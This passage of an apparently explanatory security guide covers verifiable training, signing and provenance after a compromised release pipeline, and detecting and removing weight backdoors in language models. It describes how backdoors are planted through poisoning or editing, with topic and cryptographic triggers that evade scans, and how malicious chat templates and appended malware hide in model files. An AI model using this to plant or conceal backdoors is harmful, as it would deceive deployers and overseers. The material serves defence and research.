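In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences from the training of a 1.61-billion-parameter language model. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every device, makes random choices depend only on a seed and a position, and fixes the order of the training data however many machines take part. Anyone can therefore replay a training step on a single NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the published result. Replaying the full run on one machine is infeasible, so the researchers want many volunteers to check different steps until every step has been checked. Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower, and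 the publisher has to release all the training data.

Other methods replay only a sample of the steps. If a checker replays each step with probability *q*, and the trainer cheated in *k* steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* = 1%, the checker has a 95% chance of catching a trainer who cheated in 300 steps, but only a 5% chance if the trainer cheated in five. The 5% figure matters because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Donaghy and colleagues point out.

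*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes cheating in a few places harder to hide. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update, together with hashes of the data, and chains these records so that nobody can rewrite an earlier one. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect when the training is replayed. For a model with about two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. But the fast version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine and assumes that the trainer can't copy or alter it, even though a determined trainer with full control of the machine has plenty of time to try.

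Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They let a trainer prove mathematically that an update followed the declared method, without revealing the data. Liu and Sharma think they are usually too slow, and cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with seven billion parameters would need almost 700 seconds per update, or about 12 days for a run of 1,500 steps.

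Trusted hardware is faster. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025; unrelated to MITRE's catalogue) describes a prototype that runs training inside a protected area of the processor, which signs a statement of the code it loaded. In preliminary tests on two fairly small fine-tuning jobs, this added less than 8% overhead to training. The user has to trust the chip's maker, and the prototype's protection didn't fully extend to GPUs, where most training happens.

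Two further systems check outsourced training, which the insurer might use. *OVIG* (2026) replays steps on different hardware and compares the gradients, allowing for the small differences that hardware causes even when no one cheats. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals a log of each step and uses measurements from the run to choose which parts to replay. Allowing some difference makes checks practical on ordinary hardware, but a cheater could hide small changes within it.

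All these methods need the trainer's cooperation during the run, so the insurer can't apply them to a model already trained without them. Even exact replay shows only that the declared data and code produced the weights, so every step will still match if that data contains poisoned examples.

### When the official pipeline signs malware

A valid signature on a malicious release shows that the official pipeline made it. LiteLLM acknowledged after the October 2026 attack that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

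Signatures are still worth checking because they stop anyone without access to the pipeline from substituting another file later, whether on a mirror, at a model hub or inside the insurer's own storage. They also help narrow an investigation. If a malicious file has a valid signature, investigators should start with the publisher's pipeline, keys and staff. Without one, they should start with how the file arrived.

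The third reason is that they make checks on source code enforceable. A publisher can require two people to approve every change, but this doesn't protect users who will install a package built from other code. Once users require provenance that names the official repository, an attacker has to either get past the approval rules or switch them off and leave a record, as happened in October.

LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key. According to its *Docker Image Security Guide*, each container image released since 15 November 2026 gets a short-lived Sigstore certificate for one workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. This removes a key that someone could steal, but it probably wouldn't stop a repeat of October. The attacker changed that same repository, so the images would again have the expected signature.

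### What the verifier has to write down

A verification tool can only compare what it finds with what the user expects. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* lists the values to specify. For the LiteLLM gateway, the insurer's policy could look like this:

| Field | Expected value | What a mismatch could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source repository | LiteLLM's official code repository | A build from an attacker's copy |
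| Builder | GitHub's hosted build service, with the highest SLSA level the insurer trusts it to meet | The right code, built on an attacker's machine |
| Signer | The exact release workflow and branch, with GitHub as the identity provider | A signature from another workflow or branch |
| Build settings | A list of known settings, with anything unrecognised rejected | An extra option that changes the result |
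| File | The hash of the version that the reviewer examined | A later substitution |

The signer and file checks work with an ordinary signature, but the other three need a provenance attestation. In October, the source check would have passed provenance that named only LiteLLM's release repository, even though the code came from a malicious copy. At L3, SLSA requires a complete list of outside settings but only a best effort to list what the build fetched, so the reviewer should confirm that the attestation records the repository that supplied the code.

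If the publisher doesn't state which values to expect, the insurer can use those from the first version it reviews and investigate any later change. This works only if the first version was genuine.

The policy also needs to account for when an image was published, because LiteLLM replaced its old signing key after the October attack and advises users to trust that key's signatures only on images published before the malicious release. The tool that LiteLLM recommends for blocking unsigned containers accepts an image if it matches any listed key or identity, so the insurer should remove old keys as soon as it no longer runs the images they signed.

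If a model has no signature, the insurer can add its own. Once the reviewer approves the model, they sign a manifest of its folder, and the servers check it just before every load. The servers refuse any model without the reviewer's signature, including one an engineer has just downloaded to try out.

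## Examining the weights for hidden backdoors

The reviewer's signature ensures that the servers load exactly the files the reviewer approved, but those files may already contain a weight backdoor. Suppose someone trained the insurer's model to approve any claim that mentions a certain street. The file can pass every check on its format, chat template, computation graph and signature, because the backdoor exists only in the values of the weights.

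Poisoned data, tampered training code or direct editing of a finished model can put a backdoor in the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes an editing method that needed only 15 ordinary examples and poisoned versions of them. The trigger's success rate was often close to 100% in models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. A later method used a topic, such as computer science, as the trigger instead of particular words.

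### Why the numbers are hard to read

A backdoor can consist of many small changes that matter only together. Suppose a trigger phrase shifts 1,000 internal signals by 0.01 each, and each signal normally varies by about 0.05. Nobody would notice the shift in any one signal. But a later unit that adds up all 1,000 signals receives an extra 10. If the normal variations are independent, they mostly cancel out, and their sum varies by only about 1.6 (0.05 × √1,000).

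A weight's position means little either. If someone reorders the units in a hidden layer and moves their connections with them, the model gives the same answers. Even a layer with ten units has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent orders, so a reviewer can't keep a list of suspicious positions.

Four kinds of white-box method try to get around this. Only one works without running the model.

| Method | Runs the model? | What the reviewer needs | What a positive result provides |
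| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight statistics | No | Usually a collection of similar models, some clean and some with known backdoors | A suspicion score |
| Trigger reconstruction | Yes, many times | Ordinary sample inputs | A trigger or target text to test |
| Activation probe | Yes | Examples that separate normal from hidden behaviour | A warning about one input |
| Extraction of memorised training data | Yes | The model files and some idea of the harm to test for | A trigger to test |

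### Statistics of the weight matrices

Some backdoors in classifiers leave a simple trace. The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and a trigger that pushes every input into the same class tends to make that row's sum unusually large. One TrojAI team looked for this with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the whole range. If the sums for five classes are 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.8, then

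*Q* = (5.8 − 2.6) / (5.8 − 2.1) = 0.86.

The usual 95% threshold for five values is about 0.71, so the fifth class is suspicious.

Most weight-based detectors use many statistics, such as each weight matrix's mean, largest value and singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Researchers calculate these for a collection of clean and backdoored models and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The calculation is fast, but the classifier learns only the differences between the clean and backdoored models in that collection. Reese and colleagues report that the method works less well on larger models because they have more spare weights in which to spread a backdoor.

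Fine-tuned models are easier to check because the reviewer can examine just what fine-tuning changed. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics for each LoRA adapter. Their classifier correctly identified every unseen test adapter as clean or backdoored for three families of language models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

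That perfect score may not carry over to the insurer. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that the clean models in such tests apparently contain no harmless narrow rules. A company might train its assistant to give a helpline number whenever a customer mentions a death in the family, and in the weights that rule could look much like a backdoor. Another weights-only detector, TRACE, could not find triggered backdoors without examples of backdoored updates, and with them its AUC was only 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

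*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a formula that uses only a model's weights to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. It needs no collection of poisoned models. The researchers fixed the formula before building the test backdoors, which makes it harder to tune the method to the answers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But both base models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, have fewer than 400 million weights, and 14 successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%. The method's final ranking also failed on eight models built with a penalty against it, although the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of each model.

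### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Trigger reconstruction treats the unknown trigger as something to calculate. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each class *t*, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put every image into that class:

minimise over *m* and Δ:  Σₓ ℓ(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ), *t*) + λ Σᵢ |*m*ᵢ|.

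Here *x* is a clean image, *f* is the model and Δ is the pattern on the patch. The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The first sum measures how far the model is from outputting *t*, the second measures the size of the patch, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the model is differentiable, the computer can calculate how to change each pixel to lower the total, and it repeats this until the patch stops improving.

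It usually takes a large patch to make a model classify every image as, say, a stop sign. If an attacker has trained the model to respond to a small sticker, a small patch is enough. Suppose the patches for five classes have mask sizes of 70, 82, 90, 101 and 12. The median size is 82, and the distances from it are 12, 0, 8, 19 and 70, which have a median of 12. Neural Cleanse divides the fifth class's distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, which gives 70 / (1.4826 × 12) = 3.9. It treats an unusually small mask with a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

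The search assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. It can also find small patches that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Attackers can sometimes exploit these too, so such a finding may be a real weakness even if nobody tampered with the model.

Scanning can also take too long. Existing tools such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours to scan one object-detection model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. One team met the limit by concentrating on the most promising pairs of classes.

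Language models are harder still, because the computer can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word. No token lies halfway between "street" and "road". A method called DBS starts with a weighted mixture of all the tokens and gradually forces it towards a single token. DBS worked on many text classifiers, but a chatbot has no short list of classes to try as the target.

BAIT, from the same group, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed target makes each word of that target a strong predictor of the next. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then produces the same sentence with near certainty, whatever the prompt. This works only if the backdoor has a fixed output.

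### How the detectors did in TrojAI

TrojAI began in 2020 and gives some of the best evidence on these methods, because evaluators separate from the teams that built the detectors made the test models and kept the test set on their own servers. The table shows AUC for several rounds.

| Test models | Better of two weights-only methods | Best trigger reconstruction or related method |
| --- | --- | --- |
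| Street-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware filters, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The score for weights-only methods fell from 0.96 in the 2022 round to 0.75 in the 2023 round. The 2022 object detectors came from two designs and one dataset, while the 2023 round used more varied designs and data, which made backdoors harder to detect for a classifier trained on example models. Backdoor detectors built for one round also often did poorly on the models from another.

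The perfect score for language models applies to a fairly narrow set of models. They came from a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, their triggers and targets were random sentences, and every trigger had to work at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05, so the effect depends on the detector and the task.

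Unreliable triggers matter because an attacker can often try again. If a trigger works one time in three and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%.

BAIT also did worse in an outside test than it had on TrojAI. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured detection rates of 43%, 92% and 77% on three families of models they had backdoored themselves. On a fourth family, whose models have only 270 million weights, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. The researchers work at Microsoft and were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, but BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, which explains the slow scan.

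### Probing the internal activations

A probe watches the signals inside a model, called activations, as it processes an input. The simplest kind calculates

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, and *w* and *b* come from training on examples of normal and hidden behaviour. If *s* is above a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

Reese and colleagues trained probes on TrojAI's backdoored language models, using prompts with and without the known triggers. Using the best layer for each trigger, the probes had a median AUC of 0.993. For almost all the triggers, accuracy levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so the model had already encoded the trigger by then. Detection was much easier if the attacker's text had always come straight after the trigger in training (an average AUC of 0.998) than if it had come at a random later position (0.865).

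A detector is mainly useful to a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes from generic question-and-answer pairs that didn't contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes had an AUC above 0.99 on models MacDiarmid's team had trained to misbehave. Like Briglia and colleagues' detector, such a probe works only once somebody uses the trigger, so it is better for monitoring a model in use than for deciding whether to approve it.

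Features that detect a backdoor's trigger don't necessarily control the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. It split the models' activations into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features didn't always control the switch, but turning off certain others suppressed it.

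### Microsoft's scanner and the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues exploited a different weakness. Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned examples are often repetitive and unusual, which makes them easy to memorise. A model may therefore reveal its own trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
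2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by how much the model behaves as if it had seen a trigger.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The ranking in step 3 combines three signs. For a candidate *x* and questions *p*, the score is

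*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ *A*(*x*, *p*) + δ *E*(*x*, *p*) + ζ *D*(*x*, *p*)],

and a real trigger should make it low. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while reading the question. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the question's tokens nearly ignore them. *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

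*E* is mainly the entropy of the next token, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which measures the model's uncertainty. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer causes this kind of drop.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could set off a planted backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

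| Test | Models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats one fixed sentence after the trigger | 41, with 270 million to 14 billion weights | Detected 36 (87.8%) |
| Writes insecure code after the trigger | 6, with about 4 billion and 8 billion weights | Detected 5 |
| Clean | 13 | No false alarms |

These are good results for a scanner that doesn't know the trigger, but the test was easier than the total of 47 backdoored models suggests. The researchers made 45 of them, and the other two were public research models. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and the same output, and the six in the second row shared another trigger. Half of the first group's training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many opportunities to memorise the poisoned text. An attacker who poisoned a much smaller share might leave less for the scanner to find.

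The scanner also requires more knowledge of the attack than it first appears. The researchers used different weights in the formula for the two kinds of backdoor. They also used different final tests, measuring how similar the answers became for one kind and looking for security flaws in code for the other. The insurer would have to write its own test for a backdoor that approves claims. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still correctly clear 13 clean models in a row about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner, which seems fair.

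Independent evidence on the memory method is mixed. In TrojAI's language-model round, a detector that measured unusually strong memorisation also had a perfect AUC. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free generation on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it tested the premise and not the whole scanner. It still suggests that the method is much weaker when the trigger is a topic or style that can take many forms.

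### Backdoors that provably escape detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient test, present or future, can reveal. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

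| Models covered | Assumption | What the inspector can see | What is impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Answers from the original and the backdoored model (black-box) | Finding even one input on which they differ |
| Classifiers trained with Random Fourier Features | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | All the weights and training data (white-box) | Telling the model from an honestly trained one |
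| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard, which follows if finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard | All the weights and training data (white-box) | Telling the model from an honestly trained one |

The signature backdoor adds a check to the model that changes the answer if part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Nobody without the key can make a valid signature, so testing never reveals the backdoor, and even a person who has seen some triggered inputs can't make a new triggered input. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

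In the second construction, the classifier calculates many features of the form cos(*w* · *x* + *b*) with random numbers *w*, and training only adjusts how they are combined. The attacker trains the classifier as usual but chooses the random numbers to have a hidden regularity in one secret direction. A small step in that direction changes every angle by almost exactly half a turn. Since cos(*t* + π) = −cos *t*, this flips the sign of every feature, and therefore the classifier's answer. To anyone who doesn't know the secret direction, the numbers look as random as those in a classifier without a backdoor.

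The white-box theorems cover only these simple kinds of classifier. Draguns and colleagues (2024) came closer to language models by showing how to build cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights, so that a defender with all the weights can't feasibly bring out the hidden behaviour without the secret. Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They proved that this is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but that it isn't feasible for general circuits of practical size if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong way of scrambling programs, exists.

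All these attackers do more than add bad examples to a dataset. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same protection. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and get a copy that recognises it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training will fail.

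In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was hard to learn, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a reviewer with a newly downloaded model does not have. Kaneko also tried to get them through trigger reconstruction. When the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear, this worked for sets of up to eight strings, using somewhat more examples for sets of three or more, but most attempts failed at ten.

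### What is known about real backdoors

The theorems concern what an attacker could build. They don't show that anyone has released such a model, or that ordinary poisoned language models are equally hard to detect. The detection rates for language models are limited in a similar way, because they come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, usually with a fixed phrase as the trigger and an obvious change in the output.

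The attackers who uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face in November 2026 didn't need weight backdoors. The absence of known cases may mean that attackers prefer easier methods, but it is weak evidence, because few people scan weights and a good backdoor would escape most scans. Nobody currently knows how many public models contain a weight backdoor, or what share of these backdoors the best scanner would catch.

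### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and combining the answers, so that the noise masks a small secret change. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the change can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to use a larger one. Further training is less dependable, since the signature backdoor can be built to survive it. Their white-box backdoors also require control of the random numbers used in training, so a customer can prevent them by supplying those numbers and verifying the training.

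In 2025, Goldwasser and other co-authors proved that some backdoors can be removed without detection. Suppose the correct answer *f* is a linear function of the input. Then for any random *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The defender runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*, subtracts the second answer from the first, and repeats this with other random values of *r*. The model never receives the trigger in its original form, so if it is right on most inputs, the combined answer is right too. The proof requires the true answers to have a simple mathematical structure, such as being close to linear or polynomial. Whether a letter deserves payment has no known structure of this kind, so the insurer can't rely on this guarantee.

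For language models there are only experimental methods. TrojAI scored them by

fidelity = (reduction in the trigger's success rate / original success rate) × (benchmark score afterwards / benchmark score before).

A method that cut a trigger's success from 95% to 19% and a benchmark score from 80 to 76 would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, because it removed 80% of the trigger's success and kept 95% of the benchmark score. For image classifiers, one method reached 0.97 by correcting the activations while the model ran. In the language-model round, the best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time afterwards. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved.

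More targeted methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training on the model's internal activations that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a backdoor and use it to remove an unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms. The team can try such a method on a model that has raised no alarm, but it should then repeat its ordinary quality tests, because the treatment changes the weights. A clean scan afterwards doesn't prove that the treatment worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial training left a backdoor in place and made it harder to detect.

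## A complete review of one downloaded model

In this invented case, the insurer's claims team wants a model that summarises long letters from customers. An engineer has found an open model with 8 billion weights that someone fine-tuned on insurance correspondence. It is available from a repository as a 4.9 GB GGUF file, which llama.cpp can serve on the company's own hardware. The repository also includes a custom tokenizer, which is a short Python file that the application would use to split letters too long for the model. The engineer has already tried the GGUF file on a laptop and now wants to put it on a server that holds the password to the claims database.

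### The order of the checks

Cheap checks should usually come first, but the chance that a check ends the review matters too. Suppose two checks take *c*₁ and *c*₂ minutes and reject a model with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Starting with the first takes *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ minutes on average. This is less than the reverse order if

*c*₁ / *q*₁ < *c*₂ / *q*₂.

A ten-minute check that rejects one model in 100 has a ratio of 1,000 minutes per rejected model. A 480-minute test that rejects one in 20 has a ratio of 9,600, so it should come later even though it rejects more models.

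Two rules override this formula. The reviewer saves and hashes the files before checking them, so that every check examines the same version. Nothing from the repository runs until the static checks are finished.

| Step | Working time | Who can do it | Evidence to keep | What stops the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Source and licence | 20 min | Any engineer | Link to the publisher, age of the account | Nobody can trace the model's origin, or the licence forbids the use |
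| 2. Saved copy | 15 min | Any engineer | Commit, hash of every file | Invalid signature |
| 3. Formats and file length | 10 min | Any engineer | Calculation of the surplus | Unexplained bytes |
| 4. Chat templates | 45 min | Programmer | Line-by-line comparison, sample output | A hidden instruction |
| 5. Configuration and tokenizer | 90 min | Python programmer | Notes on each file | Code that reads secrets or contacts a server |
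| 6. Serving library | 2 h | Security engineer | Component list, advisories | A reachable flaw with no fix or workaround |
| 7. Isolated run | 4 h | Security engineer | Record of files, programs and connections | Unexplained activity |
| 8. Full-precision and quantised answers | 8 h | Claims specialist and engineer | Both sets of answers | A harmful difference |
| 9. Weight scan | 8 h | Machine-learning specialist | Settings, scores, candidate triggers | A trigger that works |
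| 10. Decision and signature | 1 h | Reviewer and system owner | Signed manifest, written conclusion | An alert without an explanation |

The times are estimates for this case and add up to about 26 hours. Most of that is people reading and testing, because the scanners are fast. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) measured median times from 65 milliseconds to 14.3 seconds per file for three scanners of pickle and PyTorch files. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, needed about ten seconds per GGUF repository to extract the templates, after rewriting the original Python program in Rust, which is faster. The program fetched only the first 20 MB or so of each file. Removing duplicates then reduced roughly 156,000 files to about 50 templates worth reading.

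Reading a template doesn't require a security specialist. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can spot added conditions. The real problem, it argues, is that people don't treat templates as code that affects security. The first claim is a little optimistic when a condition is disguised, but a programmer can at least identify the lines that need an explanation.

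### Why most alerts are false

Malicious models are so rare that even a good scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. In Düzgün's scan in November, five of 226,310 GGUF repositories were malicious, by Faisal's count. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 226,305 × 0.01 ≈ 2,263 false alarms, so the share of its alerts that are real is

5 / (5 + 2,263) = 0.22%.

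The counts are published, but the 1% false-alarm rate is only an illustration. It matches the rate that Trail of Bits measured for Fickling on pickle files, and the rate for a GGUF scanner could be higher or lower. At ten minutes per alarm, somebody would spend about 377 hours checking harmless repositories to find five malicious ones.

Network security has had the same problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that false alarm percentages had fallen about tenfold in the nearly twenty years since Axelsson's original paper, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

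The result also depends on what counts as malicious. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contained code that could run commands on a vulnerable server, and four changed the model's answers. On those 185,000 models, the same scanner would raise about 1,850 false alarms, and 1.3% of its alerts would be real. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, examined actual alerts from pickle scanning on Hugging Face and concluded that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" were harmless.

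As with packages, a scanner that is impractical for a whole platform can still suit one company. If the insurer reviews 40 models a year, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm every two and a half years. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports that even a 10% rate produced only 1.24 false alarms a day at a large software company with 584 Python dependencies, and checking them took a few minutes.

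An alert with a 0.22% chance of being real is still worth investigating. If a compromised server would cost the insurer £2 million, ignoring the alert loses £4,400 on average, far more than an hour of the reviewer's time costs.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the reviewer runs a second check on every repository the first one flagged, and the second check also catches all five malicious repositories and has a false positive rate of 1%. How much the second check helps depends on how many of the 2,263 harmless repositories it flags again.

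| Second check | False alarms left | Share of remaining alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| Errors independent of the first check's | 23 | 18% |
| Flags half of the same harmless repositories | 1,132 | 0.4% |
| Flags all of the same harmless repositories | 2,263 | 0.2% |

Multiplying the two false positive rates, 1% × 1% = 0.01%, is correct only if the two checks' false positives are independent. Otherwise, the reviewer has to multiply the first rate by the second check's false positive rate *among the harmless files that the first check flagged*. That rate can be close to 100% if both tools flag files for the same feature.

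Lan and colleagues found this when they tested scanners on groups of closely related files they had built, some malicious and some harmless. ModelAudit and Fickling both gave a verdict on 50 of the harmless groups, and both flagged all 50, because they treat unusual pickle code as dangerous even when it does no harm. Checking one scanner's result against the other's therefore removed none of those false alarms. ModelScan raised no false alarms, but it reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 groups whose status was known. A reviewer who required ModelScan to confirm every alert and treated an unfinished scan as clean would have accepted 48 of the 70 malicious groups. The files were synthetic, so these rates don't apply to public models.

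Misses can overlap in the same way. If two checks each miss 10% of malicious models, 1% get past both when the errors are independent, but 10% do when both checks miss the same models. Both will miss any type of attack that neither is designed to detect, which is why neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged November's GGUF files.

Checks that examine different things overlap less. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, so requiring two scanners to agree would have discarded most of the alerts. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged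 6.8% of those but 75.3% of the skills judged merely suspicious. The registry's judgments came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they don't prove which scanner was right.

The insurer should therefore investigate an alert from any check and use a different kind of evidence to confirm or dismiss it. If a scanner flags a template, reading the template will help more than running another scanner with similar rules.

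### Handling an alert

1. Reproduce the alert without loading the file. The reviewer reruns the check on the saved copy and finds the exact bytes or lines responsible.
2. Compare that part with the publisher's original.
3. Leave the suspicious part behind if possible. For example, the team can replace a template or convert the publisher's safetensors weights itself. This doesn't remove a weight backdoor.
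4. If the cause is still unclear, run the file in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection or secrets.
5. Reject the model if nobody can explain the alert by the end of the day. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that it is malicious, because the team can choose another model.

### A real finding after 45 minutes

At step 1, the reviewer learns that the repository belongs to a nine-day-old account that converted someone else's model. This warrants caution but not rejection, since volunteers make many GGUF files. KIberblick recommends starting from the link on the original developer's website and checking who runs the account, because a familiar model name, likes and downloads are very weak evidence.

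At step 3, the reviewer finds that the file is larger than it should be. According to the tensor table, the weights end at byte 4,920,734,272, but the file is 4,932,334,272 bytes. Padding could account for at most 31 of the 11,600,000 extra bytes. A second program gives the same result. The file's hash matches the one on Hugging Face, which rules out a damaged download, and two other GGUF files in the repository have the same surplus. The reviewer rejects the repository after 45 minutes and skips the remaining 25 hours of checks. The security team later identifies the extra bytes as a compressed Windows program.

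The engineer's laptop may also be infected. In the November attack, loading the file did no harm unless someone ran the command that the model printed, and the engineer can't remember whether they did. The security team disconnects the laptop, keeps the file as evidence and changes the engineer's passwords from another machine, as KIberblick advises. It doesn't try to stop suspicious processes first, because the November trojan marked its own process as critical, so ending it would crash Windows. The insurer also has to find out quickly whether data-protection law requires it to report the incident.

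### A false alarm in the template

The team goes back to the person who fine-tuned the model, who publishes the original weights as safetensors. The reviewer starts again at step 1, and the team converts the weights to GGUF itself. The reviewer finds no surplus at step 3, but at step 4 the template produces different text from the base model's template in two of ten sample conversations.

Such differences are common. *ggufdoctor*, a tool that checks the templates in GGUF files, comes with a survey of 400 popular repositories. The survey could compare 185 of them with their source models, and 26 of those (14.1%) produced a different prompt from the source. In 20 of the 26, the difference appeared in conversations that involved tools. One of the mismatches was in a GGUF model that Qwen itself published. Hodgkinson also found mismatches and could generally explain them by harmless layout differences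 or by the program the template was written for.

In the insurer's case, the two conversations for which the templates produce different text both include tools. A line-by-line comparison shows seven changed lines, which arrange the tool descriptions differently, and none of them reads the user's message. The two templates produce identical text for 200 old claim letters. The assistant won't use tools, so the reviewer switches to the base model's template, records the reason and closes the alert.

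This comparison isn't always possible. In the *ggufdoctor* survey, 215 repositories had no usable counterpart, including 71 that named no base model and 59 that named one that no longer existed. Without a counterpart, the reviewer has to read the whole template as code.

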